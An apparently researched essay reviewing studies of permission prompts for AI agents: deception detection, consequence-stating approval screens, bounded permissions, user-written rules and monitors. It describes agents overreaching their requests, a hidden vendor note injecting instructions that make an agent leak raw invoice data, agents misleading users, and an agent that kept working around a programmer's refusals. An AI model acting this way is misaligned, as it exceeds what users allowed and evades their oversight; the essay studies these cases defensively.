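People can hold more than one of these ideas. In a session with a single chat window, the participant who wanted a plan to check that the agent had understood also wanted to keep it out of the health app. This suggests that the subject of a request may matter as much as where it appears. People may think of a partner when the request involves a travel plan, but of a guard when it involves health records. An experiment that compared chat with a web page using only one kind of request could easily miss this.

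### Trust carried over from delegation

Treating the assistant as a partner could also make people less likely to question what it tells them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied how often people notice when an agent misleads them during a task they have given it. They recruited 303 people online, of whom 89% had at least a bachelor's degree and 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs. Each person completed three everyday or professional tasks with an agent and saw one of three kinds of warning. The researchers then asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable.

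| Warning | Noticed something |
|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder with each of the agent's responses | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the person when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

These figures include people who answered "unsure" as well as those who answered "yes". When the notice came at the start, only 2.7% correctly identified what had happened.

The comparison between warnings is less reliable than the percentages suggest. Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people but report group sizes of 183, 60 and 60 in their results. They also count 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed a deception, which is higher than any figure in the table, though even by this count most participants noticed none. The table's percentages may be averages over tasks rather than people, although the paper defines them as shares of participants.

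Detection also varied by task. For writing a cover letter, it rose from 6.3% with the notice at the start to 40% with the interrupting alert. For choosing transport for a trip, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Li and colleagues think this is because a letter is easy to check at a glance, while travel options take more work to compare. The Lisbon errand is closer to the travel task, because checking whether 243 euros is the best available fare would require the person to repeat much of the search they asked the assistant to do.

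The researchers attribute the low rates to delegation, which they say changes the question in people's minds from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?" People are wary of an email from a stranger, but they have chosen to give the agent a job and want to see it finished. This is plausible, and one participant said they missed the warnings because they were concentrating on the task. But the study had no comparison group that saw the same misleading information without delegating anything. It shows that people often miss deception by an agent, but not whether they would have noticed it more often on a web page.

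The trust figures are also inconclusive. People who had little trust in the agent's answers during a task noticed something odd 23% of the time, compared with 7% for those with more trust. But noticing something odd would itself reduce trust, so low trust could be the cause or the effect. Trust measured beforehand is a fairer test, but the results were mixed. Those who noticed a deception had started with slightly lower trust on average (3.68 out of 5, against 3.96), yet when the researchers divided people into low-trust and high-trust groups, both noticed at nearly the same rate, about 8%.

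A misled agent can supply the details for its own permission prompt, which may name the wrong recipient or an inflated price and still look normal. A user who thinks the agent is checking that it understood the request will compare the prompt with that request. For example, if the user asked for a Friday flight to Lisbon for less than 250 euros and the prompt offers one, the comparison gives them no reason to check whether the same seat costs 190 euros on the airline's own site.

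The warnings could also backfire. People who saw the reminders or alerts but didn't notice the deception often reported that their trust had increased, and one said that the alert had improved their "overall sense of safety". A permission prompt might also reassure people by making the assistant look careful, without helping them to spot a wrong price. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues tested warnings rather than requests for approval.

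## Experiments on what the prompt shows

A person can catch a wrong price or recipient only if the prompt includes something to check it against. Designers can add details to the prompt, rearrange the existing ones, or offer narrower answers than "Allow" and "Always allow". The most direct evidence about agents comes from two small 2026 experiments, in each of which the researchers tested their own design.

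### Authorisation screens before agents

In *I'm Allowing What?*, Tam, Reeder and Schechter tested 17 ways of listing what a Facebook application could do once installed. The lists used paragraphs, outlines, tables, pictures or icons. They ran the sessions in 2009 with 33 Facebook users. In most rounds, people saw a list for a few seconds and then answered a question from memory, such as whether the application could change their photos.

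No design was significantly easier to take in than the others, but people did better when permissions were grouped by action ("see: photos, events, notes") than by resource ("photos: see, change"). With little time to read, they averaged 0.545 when grouped by action and 0.390 when grouped by resource, on a scale where 0 is what guessing would give and 1 means every answer was right. The questions also put the action first, which may have raised the scores for grouping by action.

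The amount of information made a bigger difference. People scored 0.795 after two seconds with a list of resources alone, but only 0.492 after eight seconds with a list that also gave the actions. People most often chose icons for real use, although they did not remember more from them.

These participants never had to decide whether to install anything. Tam and colleagues suspected that the hardest problem might be convincing people that such screens were worth reading. The lists also covered only what an application *might* do, whereas an agent's prompt can describe the action the agent is about to take and the steps that led to it.

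### An approval screen that states the consequence

Those earlier steps can make a harmless-looking request harmful, as with the travel dates sent to the bicycle seller. In the main example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request itself looks harmless because the user has approved the recipient and the tool is allowed.

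The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four prompts. After two practice rounds, each person decided on 12 requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Six of the requests were legitimate and six broke the user's original restriction. The last column of the table below gives a hypothetical equivalent for the Lisbon errand.

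| Prompt | What it displayed | Equivalent for the Lisbon errand |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | A short description of the action | "Pay for your flight?" |
| Action details | The exact details of the call as well | "Pay the airline 268 euros for Friday's flight" |
| Chronological log | Those details, the original instruction and every earlier step in order | The same, with "under 250 euros" and a list of steps, one of which added a 25-euro bag |
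| Consequence-oriented | The same facts as the log, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | "The assistant added a 25-euro bag. Paying now would charge 268 euros in total." |

The last two prompts contained the same facts so that the researchers could separate the effect of arrangement from the effect of information. A careful reader of the log could work out that the attachment contained raw invoice rows. In the consequence-oriented prompt, which the researchers call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, a statement above the buttons reads "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that the agent would send it to the auditor. This prompt also shows the user's restriction at the top and highlights the relevant steps.

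The prompt never labels a request as a violation, so the reader still has to compare the request with "summary totals only". If the prompt included such a label, nobody could tell whether people did better because of the arrangement or because the software had given them the answer. But besides rearranging the steps, the ledger directs the reader's attention by picking out a few relevant ones from as many as twelve.

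| Measure | Conventional | Action details | Chronological log | Consequence-oriented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved, of 120 | 66 (55.0%) | 52 (43.3%) | 39 (32.5%) | 29 (24.2%) |
| Legitimate requests approved, of 120 | 110 (91.7%) | 108 (90.0%) | 105 (87.5%) | 103 (85.8%) |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
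| Workload, from a standard questionnaire | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |
| Error in confidence (Brier score) | 0.210 | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.143 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome. An answer given with 90% confidence scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if it is right and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower scores mean people had a better idea of when they might be mistaken.

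Most of the fall in unsafe approvals, from 55.0% to 32.5%, came from adding information. That information took effort to read, and the median decision took more than twice as long. The measured benefit may also be exaggerated, because the first two prompts omitted the user's restriction. Real users write the restriction themselves and may remember it, at least if the request comes soon afterwards. The log added the restriction and the history together, so it is unclear which helped more.

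The evidence that better arrangement helps is weaker. After allowing for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. Under their model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies between a reduction of 19.7 points and an increase of 3.8 (the 95% credible interval), so the ledger may have helped a great deal or not at all.

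The 5.1-point gain in comprehension was similarly uncertain (−4.1 to 14.8). People were about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, and the interval for this difference barely excluded zero. Workload hardly differed. The researchers can't rule out that the ledger made people refuse noticeably more legitimate requests. They call their analysis exploratory and did not preregister it.

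Half the requests were unsafe, which is probably far more than most people will meet in practice and gives volunteers good reason to stay alert. Comprehension doesn't always affect decisions. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026), a randomised experiment on privacy policies, some participants could consent regardless of their score on a quiz about the policy. Among them, 96.9% of those who reached the comprehension threshold agreed, as did 97.3% of those who didn't.

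### What the ledger missed

People using the ledger still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They approved 7 of the 40 in which the violation was visible in the request itself, such as a forbidden recipient, and 22 of the 80 in which it depended on earlier steps.

The ledger gave no advantage over the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each prompt. Suppose an assistant copies a passport number into some trip notes, merges the notes into an itinerary and then asks to send the itinerary to a hotel. A single sentence about the itinerary may not convey where the number came from. The researchers suggest a small diagram of the steps for such cases but haven't tested one. With only 30 decisions per prompt, the result is useful mainly as a guide to further research.

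The participants also saw only correct consequence statements. In a real product, a separate program would have to work these out from a record of the agent's actions. The researchers built such a monitor and tested it without human participants. It flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and marked the other 6 as having too little evidence to judge. It raised false alerts for 5 of 120 harmless requests. With incomplete records, it caught only 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 69 when the records were complete. If the monitor misses a violation, the prompt may reassure the person about a dangerous request. The researchers say a future study should test whether people notice wrong statements.

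The monitor could also block actions without asking anyone. With one agent, blocking every action that raised an alert or had too little evidence to judge cut the runs with unsafe effects from 52 of 120 to 6, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. The researchers would therefore let software handle clear violations and send uncertain cases to people, showing them what evidence is missing.

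Clearer displays may also make people more confident in wrong answers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record of an agent's work to set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people who used it to check the agent's answers found errors faster than with the original display, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than they were with the original display.

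The ledger study, by contrast, found better-matched confidence. But both studies were small, and one group was approving actions while the other was checking finished answers. An incident from an earlier part of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' research also supports the ledger's use of an independent record. One participant read in the agent's log that three items had gone into a shopping cart and believed it, but the browser had added only two.

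### How ConLeash limits "Always allow"

The ledger helps people judge an action but doesn't narrow what they permit. ConLeash, the system in *Options, Not Clicks*, works on that second problem. It runs between an assistant and its outside tools, and turns "Always allow" into a permission with limits. The researchers give the example of an agent answering a product inquiry:

1. The agent calls a file-search tool to look for prices in the folder `/project/sales/`.
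2. ConLeash holds the call. A language model translates it into four labels: where the data comes from (this folder), where it goes (the agent's working context), whether it is sensitive (no), and what the call does (read).
3. Ordinary software, with no model involved, compares the labels with the permissions already stored. None of them covers this search, so ConLeash asks the user.
4. The prompt offers permissions of different widths, such as searching only the current file or searching the whole folder. The user chooses the folder.
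5. ConLeash stores a rule that allows reading non-sensitive data in `/project/sales/`.
6. Later searches in that folder go ahead without a prompt. When the agent tries to search `/home/`, ConLeash asks again.

With an ordinary "Always allow", the search of `/home/` would have gone ahead unnoticed. Under ConLeash, a stored rule covers a new call only if all four labels fit:

source ⊑ source′ and destination ⊑ destination′ and sensitivity ⊑ sensitivity′ and effect ⊑ effect′

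The marked terms belong to the rule and the others to the new call. The symbol ⊑ means "no broader than". Searching `/home/` fails the first condition. Deleting a price list in `/project/sales/` would fail the last condition, because the rule allows only reading.

This depends on the model choosing the right labels in step 2. If it marks a confidential price list as non-sensitive, the software will apply the wrong rule. In the researchers' tests, labelling took 4.69 seconds per call, while the comparison took 8.2 milliseconds.

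*SkillGuard* (2026) proposes a similar option, "Allow this session", which stops repeated prompts but keeps the limits on the original permission. Its evaluation didn't test that prompt with people.

### What people did with bounded choices

Sixteen people tried ConLeash in sessions of about an hour, completing nine tasks each. Only six of the tasks compared ConLeash with a standard prompt offering "Allow", "Deny" and "Always allow", and each person did three of those six with each prompt. In the other three tasks, people wrote a rule in advance and used only ConLeash.

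The six comparison tasks replayed recorded agent sessions, and in four of them the agent went beyond the user's request. In one, the user asked the agent to email a project update to colleagues at Acme, and it also sent confidential revenue figures to two outside addresses.

People chose a bounded "Always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% for the ordinary "Always allow". ConLeash let 41.9% of calls through under permissions the person had already granted. The median rating for "I understood what I was authorizing" was 5 out of 5 with ConLeash and 4 with the standard prompt. Median confidence that later actions would stay within what the person intended was 5 with ConLeash and 3 with the standard prompt. Participants also found ConLeash less disruptive and quicker to answer, and 15 of the 16 preferred it.

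The researchers don't report how often people approved the harmful actions with each prompt, so the results don't show that people made safer decisions. Granting bounded permissions more often doesn't necessarily mean more protection, because permanently opening a whole folder gives the agent more access than allowing one search. The researchers argue that a limit gives people another chance to object when the agent crosses it. This is an advantage over an unlimited grant, but it doesn't help if the folder contains something the person had forgotten about.

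The researchers recruited only 16 participants, partly through departmental mailing lists. One of the researchers moderated each session by video call, which may have made participants more careful or more polite about the new design. In the screening questions, only 3 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always allow" just to get rid of them. In the study, however, they chose the ordinary "Always allow" in fewer than one in seven decisions, so their behaviour there may not predict what they would do when busy and alone.

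Afterwards, the researchers described four situations in which an ordinary "Always allow" had let an agent do more than the user intended. In each case, most participants said they hadn't expected it. This is stronger evidence that the ordinary button has a problem than that ConLeash solves it.

The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six software developers. ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond an earlier permission, while "Always allow" caught none. But the researchers used ConLeash's own definition of a boundary to decide which calls counted, so "Always allow", which sets no boundaries, could not have caught any.

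### Information, arrangement or narrower options

Wang and colleagues treat the amount of information in a prompt and the answers it offers as separate design choices. The ledger experiment changed the information and its arrangement but kept the same choice between approving and denying. ConLeash changed the answers, but an option that names a folder also shows people where the agent is searching, so some of the improvement in how well people felt they understood the prompt may have come from that information.

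*OAuthHub* (2026) proposes a program on the user's own device that fetches data from a provider and passes on only what an app needs. Zoom, for example, would receive upcoming Zoom meetings instead of the whole calendar. In a survey, 100 people saw either an ordinary OAuth request or the narrower version and were asked how likely they would be to grant it.

Across the three apps in the survey, between 91% and 97% of people understood that the ordinary request gave full access, and between 87% and 97% correctly identified the limits of the narrower one. But with the narrower request, the share who said they were unlikely to grant access fell from 42.5% to 12.0% for Zoom, by 56% for Uber, and by 78% for the note-taking app Notability. One participant would have let Uber see a folder of travel emails but not the whole mailbox. The survey asked about people's intentions with ordinary apps, so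 it doesn't establish what they would do when an agent interrupts them, but it suggests that some refusals are objections to how much access is requested rather than to granting any.

Adding facts to a prompt or arranging it better helps only people who read it. A narrow permission can limit the damage even when someone clicks without reading, unless they click the broadest option. But it doesn't ensure that the approved action is the right one. For example, an agent limited to spending 243 euros can still buy a ticket for the wrong Friday.

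### Chat card or page (inference)

None of these experiments compared a chat card with a web page, so the judgements in this table are inferences from each design's length and the information it requires.

| Design | What it changes | In a chat card | On a provider's page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact action details | More information | Fits easily | Fits if the assistant's app sends the details |
| Full chronological log | More information | Too long, except behind a link | Has room, but the provider lacks most of the history |
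| Consequence statement | Better arrangement | Fits, with the evidence behind a link | Fits, but the provider must rely on another party's record |
| Grouping by action | Better arrangement | Fits | Fits, and suits long lists of scopes |
| Bounded choices | Narrower options | Fits if there are only a few | Fits if the provider supports narrower grants |

A consequence statement seems to belong in the chat, because the assistant's app has the instruction and can record the steps, while the calendar provider has neither. The provider's page could display "You asked for one new event" only if the app sent it the instruction, and the provider couldn't check whether the app had quoted it correctly. Sending the full history would also tell the provider more about the person's activities.

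The evidence behind the statement does not fit on a card. Opening it beside the conversation would keep the instruction in view but give the person more to watch. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that overseeing an agent on screen helped people avoid manipulative interfaces but also narrowed their attention and added mental effort. A separate page that opens only on request might be easier to manage, although people who rarely read prompts may never open it.

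Bounded choices could work on a chat card or on the provider's own page. A limit chosen on the card holds only if the assistant's app applies it. If the provider offers the choice on its page and builds the limit into the token, its server can refuse requests outside that limit, even when the app makes a mistake.

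## Experiments on when to ask and who sets the rules

Someone choosing between a narrow and a broad "Always allow" still has to decide in the middle of a task, when they mostly want it finished. They could instead write their rules before the agent starts, but in an experiment that compared this with two alternatives, the people who wrote rules let more unrequested actions through.

### Rules written before the agent starts

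For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan had 113 people in the United States supervise a simulated assistant through one day of errands and travel. None of them worked in the software industry. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for what the person had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, or actions that went beyond the request, such as buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the person's private messages.

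Everyone saw the same descriptions, but three groups made their decisions differently:

- One group allowed or denied every action.
- A second group had automatic review. A language model let 8 actions through and sent the other 10 to the person, including all seven cases of overreach.
- A third group first wrote one rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Each rule could be "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never". Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

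| | Approve every action | Automatic review | Rules written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent deciding, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than those with automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead in every group. The rules cut the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time, because people had to write them first.

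The result for automatic review is weak evidence about models that approve or block actions on their own, because this model referred every case of overreach to a person, and people did all the blocking. It usefully removed eight prompts about harmless actions, but a less cautious model could have approved the lounge pass without referring it to a person.

### Why "Ask me first" let more through

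People chose "Ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "Never" for 16 and "Do it automatically" for 10. Most of the rules therefore left the decision for the person to make later in the day.

Together, the 35 people with rules faced 245 cases of overreach, and 148 went ahead. They approved 133 of these by hand, and the other 15 ran under "Do it automatically" rules.

This explains why the rules offered little extra protection, but not why they did worse than having no rules. If people had answered these prompts as the first group did, only the 15 automatic cases could have lowered the blocking rate, by about 6 points. The actual gap was 20 points, so most of it must come from people answering the prompts differently, or from chance differences between the groups. The approval rates were higher for every one of the seven actions:

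| Overreach approved when the person was asked | Approve every action | Automatic review | Rules written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
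| Post publicly that the person is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Some of this comes from who received the prompts. People who had written "Never" for private information got no prompts about their messages, so those who did get them were a more willing group. But the overall blocking rate, which includes those automatic refusals, was still lower.

Yan didn't ask people why they approved, so the explanations here are guesses. Perhaps writing rules made them feel that they had already taken precautions, much as some people in Li and colleagues' study felt safer after a warning they hadn't acted on. They may also have used "Ask me first" to mean "probably yes".

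People's reasons for avoiding firmer rules are clearer. Before the simulated day, everyone answered two questions about each category. For spending, one was about a necessary fee and the other about an optional extra. People whose two answers differed usually went on to choose "Ask me first" (53 of 66 cases). That seems sensible, since "Never" would have blocked the airport ride and "Do it automatically" would have bought the lounge pass. But it doesn't explain the rules for private information. Both questions there described access the person hadn't requested, and 23 of the 35 still chose "Ask me first".

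The approvals were not clearly mistakes, although the word "overreach" suggests they were. The prompts stated the amount or the data in plain language, and a person who reads "Add $12 travel insurance" and clicks "Allow" has expressly authorized it. Almost everyone was happy for the assistant to call the airport. More worryingly, in 56 cases someone had said beforehand that the assistant should never do such a thing but then wrote an "Ask me first" rule covering it, and in 24 of those cases the person approved the action. These people may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or clicked without much thought.

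Yan suggests that software could show people which actions would trigger an "Ask me first" rule, and could turn repeated approvals into narrower rules, such as allowing messages to a particular recipient.

### What a day without stakes can show

Nobody in this experiment could lose money or have their messages read. The lounge pass effectively cost participants nothing, so the approval rates are poor evidence of how often people would let an agent buy one with their own card. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence because everyone had equally little at stake, but it could also change if the stakes were real. Someone about to connect their real bank account might write "Never" much more readily, and the rules would then block more actions.

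Sessions averaged about 11 minutes, too short for anyone to regret an approval and tighten a rule. Any saving from fewer prompts would also take weeks to build up. Recruitment was also a problem because Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random but later added people only to the group with rules. Among the original recruits, the gap was 25 points rather than 20, though only 16 of them had written rules.

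A real product would also need software to decide which tools count as "spending money". Yan built a language-model classifier for this and compared it with three people's labels for 120 tools. Under a "Never" rule, the classifier would have failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should cover and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. The experiment used labels checked by hand, so participants' rules were enforced more accurately than they would have been with this classifier.

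### The cost of interrupting and the cost of redoing work

A person who wants the agent to ask still has to decide how often it should. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a scheduling problem. An agent that stops too often wastes the person's time, while one that stops only at the end may have built several steps on an early mistake.

The researchers first watched eight people use three existing agents. When something went wrong, people usually confirmed that the result was bad, went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything from there. In one travel task, the agent's list of actions included a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July. Catching such an error early in a real booking would save a good deal of work.

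In the researchers' shopping task, each of the eight steps has an 87.5% chance of being right and takes 20 seconds to redo. If we assume a check takes the person 10 seconds, is it worth stopping for one after step 4?

1. The chance of at least one mistake in the first four steps is 1 − 0.875⁴, or about 41%.
2. If nobody notices until the end, the agent has to redo steps 5 to 8 as well, which takes 4 × 20 = 80 seconds.
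3. The check therefore saves about 0.41 × 80 = 33 seconds on average, and costs 10.

So the check is worth it. A single check after step 7 would save barely more time than it takes, because it could save only one step, or 0.61 × 20 = 12 seconds. If each step were 99% reliable, the check after step 4 would save about 3 seconds and take 10, so the agent should continue without checking.

The full model also counts the time spent finding and correcting mistakes, and allows for the agent failing again. If the person last checked at step *i* and will next check at step *j*, the expected time to finish is:

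T(i, j) = check + P(no mistake) × B(j) + Σ P(first mistake at m) × [find + correct + redo + B(m − 1)]

B(*j*) is the shortest expected time from step *j* to the end, and the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. The software works backwards from the final step, where there is always a check, and finds the best next check from each point. In the researchers' five-step example, the first two steps are each 70% reliable and the rest are between 85% and 90%. Under the resulting schedule, a person who has verified the first step checks again after the second and third steps, and then only at the end.

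Zhou and colleagues tested this with 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every task twice, once with the model's schedule of checks and once with a single check at the end. The schedule cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. It cut the time by about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and by 2% when the mistake came in the middle, but added 4.5% when the mistake came late.

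Every trial in that comparison contained a mistake. When the agent makes no mistakes, the extra checks only take time, so the average saving in ordinary use would be smaller. No group in the experiment checked every step, although the researchers simulated other schedules.

More importantly for consent, these checks come after the agent has acted, whereas a permission prompt comes before. In the model, the agent can fix every mistake by trying again, so only time is lost. That is reasonable for finding a Lisbon fare but not for paying for it, because redoing the steps won't refund a ticket for the wrong Friday. Even a 2% chance of losing 243 euros is an expected loss of nearly 5 euros, which most people would spend ten seconds to avoid. Zhou and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest future work on compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

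The model also works only when choices are clearly right or wrong. In the early study, an agent chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links, and people couldn't easily say whether this was a mistake. Such a choice depends on what the person wants, so a schedule based on error rates can't prompt the agent to ask about it.

### What people would share, and how well a model can guess

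An agent could ask less often if it could predict the person's answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people online and asked them to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about sharing data for a task. The possible answers were "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" and "never share". In five of the questions, the assistant also requested data that the task didn't need. The researchers warned people that this could happen, and began with questions about privacy to make them more careful.

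People still shared too much. Only 3% never did so, and nobody made the appropriate choice for every item. When people wrongly believed that a piece of data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. Even when they recognised that it was unnecessary, they shared it 37.5% of the time.

People also withheld data that tasks needed. For example, they refused to share passport information in 54% of requests. Wu and colleagues call this under-permissioning, but it isn't necessarily an error. The researchers judged each choice against their own list of what the tools required, and someone may understand that an airline needs a passport number and still prefer to type it in themselves.

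People's choices varied a good deal by subject. They chose "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment requests but only 22.2% of financial ones, and "never share" for 2.9% of entertainment requests and 16.9% of financial ones. A single rule for travel would miss differences within that subject. People gave lasting permission to use the calendar in 43.9% of travel cases but cloud storage in only 17.8%, probably because the storage held passport scans and visas.

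The researchers then used a language model to predict people's choices from their other answers, their background and the choices of similar people. They tested it on questions it hadn't been given before.

| How the prediction worked | Requests decided | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Background only, with none of the person's earlier choices | All | 66.9% |
| Guessing "share" every time (calculated from the totals) | All | 69.3% |
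| Choices from 1 to 4 earlier tasks | All | 77.7% |
| All the available choices, from 4 to 16 tasks | All | 85.1% |
| The same, but only when the model was confident | 25.9% | 94.4% |

The model did worse than always guessing the same answer until it was given some of the person's own choices. It got its best result when it left about three-quarters of the requests to the person. It was less accurate for finance (81.5%) than for entertainment (86.8%), and in finance it often withheld data that people would have shared. When it decided every request, it would have released 15.2% of the data that people had said never to share.

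These tests also left out the hardest cases. Wu and colleagues scored the model only on "always share" and "never share", but people gave one of those answers less than half the time and otherwise wanted the assistant to ask again, as most of Yan's participants did. The model also learned from and was tested on choices made in the same sitting, so the test can't show whether its predictions would be right a month later. The 24 approvals that contradicted an earlier "never" suggest that people's answers can shift within minutes.

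### Whether a predicted choice is consent

As with the extra 18 euros for the Lisbon flight, correctly guessing what someone would agree to isn't the same as getting their agreement.

Wu and colleagues' main argument for automation is that the alternatives don't work. Nobody can list in advance all the data an agent will need. Asking about each item would interrupt people so often that they would gain little from the agent and might stop paying attention. Earlier research on voice assistants found that people want control but dislike frequent prompts. Since people's choices are fairly consistent within a subject, the researchers would have software handle the predictable ones and send uncertain ones to the person, who could also correct the software or withdraw permissions.

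This is a reasonable case for reducing prompts, but it doesn't turn the predictions into consent. It may support consent at an earlier point, when the person switches the predictor on. That would be a rather vague standing permission, because it would cover whatever the model predicts the person would share. Someone could meaningfully agree to this for film preferences, where a wrong guess does little harm. It is much harder to see how they could understand what they were authorising if the permission also covered their bank details and the model sometimes released data they wanted to keep private.

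A wrong refusal is also easier to fix than a wrong disclosure. The assistant can ask the person, which takes a few seconds, but nobody can take back a passport number once it is shared. A cautious product could therefore use predictions to refuse requests or to decide which ones need a prompt, and still require a click before releasing anything sensitive. Wu and colleagues suggest leaving out data types on which people disagree widely, which in their results include passport documents.

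The test counts a prediction as correct if it matches what the person chose, even if they chose carelessly, so accuracy doesn't imply good judgement. A model trained on someone who shares too much will learn to share too much for them. The study also covers only access to data, so it doesn't support predicting that someone would approve a payment.

### Comparing designs with simulated users

These experiments used different tasks and measures, so they can't show which approach is best overall. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a test bed to compare several approaches under the same conditions. One part runs an agent with interchangeable ways of handling permissions, and the other evaluates those methods automatically. They tested six designs in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user answering the prompts.

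The researchers found that user input could significantly strengthen security. They give the example of an agent managing an inbox that receives a request for the details of a family reunion. Often only the user knows whether the sender is a relative. They also found that having AI assist with the user's decisions could improve usability by reducing mental effort. No design was best in every situation, and the results depended on whether the simulated users behaved realistically, for instance by tiring of prompts.

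One of the designs turns a single decision into a broader rule. Yan notes that the simulations showed that a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one. Someone who lets the agent send reunion details to a cousin hasn't necessarily agreed to send them to everyone who claims to be family.

Simulated users let researchers repeat the same situation many times while changing only the permission design, which would be slow and expensive with people. But researchers decide how simulated users respond, so they can't use them to discover unexpected human behavior. In Yan's experiment, for example, people unexpectedly approved more overreach after writing their own rules. If the experiment had used simulated users that always refused overreach, the same rules would have looked safe, because every "Ask me first" would have ended in a refusal.

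## Interviews and usage records of repeated approvals

Programmers who work with coding agents can describe from experience how quickly they tire of permission prompts, because an agent may ask before every command it runs and every file it changes. Researchers who simulate users have to guess this rate. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission prompts. Fewer than half of those 107 said they read the requests carefully.

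### What programmers say they do

The survey's answer options came from the interviews, and people could choose more than one.

| Answer | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| I read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| I look mainly at the command or title | 25.2% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

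The share who skim equals the share who have become less careful, but these were separate answers and may have come from different people. The wording of the questions also affected the results. Elsewhere in the survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, far more than said they read requests carefully. Some people may count a glance at the file name as close attention.

One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests were so similar. Another still reads every request and finds it exhausting. A third often approves requests without much thought when rushing to finish something.

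People said they were more careful when a request looked risky or out of place. Of those asked, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. Nearly a third are more careful at work than on personal projects. Some interviewees relax when the agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach.

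Many would also never grant certain permissions. Of the 107, 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data, 58.9% to email or other personal information, and 56.1% would never grant administrator rights. Only 23.4% ruled out deletion, though 69.2% were less likely to allow it. Almost everyone (98.1%) was more comfortable with read-only access. But read-only access could still expose the sensitive data that many would withhold, because an agent that can read a folder can read any passwords stored in it.

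Surveys like this are useful for finding out which requests worry people, but they measure attention poorly. Someone who clicks "Allow" without looking may not remember the prompt, and people may not like to admit carelessness, although most participants in the ConLeash study admitted it. The volunteers came from professional contacts, social media and online forums, so they may also have had unusually strong views about agents.

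The interviews also revealed a problem with refusals. One programmer refused several of Codex's requests while using it to fix a bug. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the programmer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected those refusals. Salerno and colleagues want tools to separate refusing one action ("don't read my passwords file") from ruling out a whole approach ("don't do anything that needs my password"). A usage log would count each refusal as a successful "no", even if the agent then reached the same result another way.

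### The 93% approval rate

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The figure is for manual mode, where the agent asks before running commands or changing files. It is a share of prompts rather than people, so a few heavy users could affect it a lot. Anthropic doesn't give the number of prompts, the period covered or the share of requests that were dangerous.

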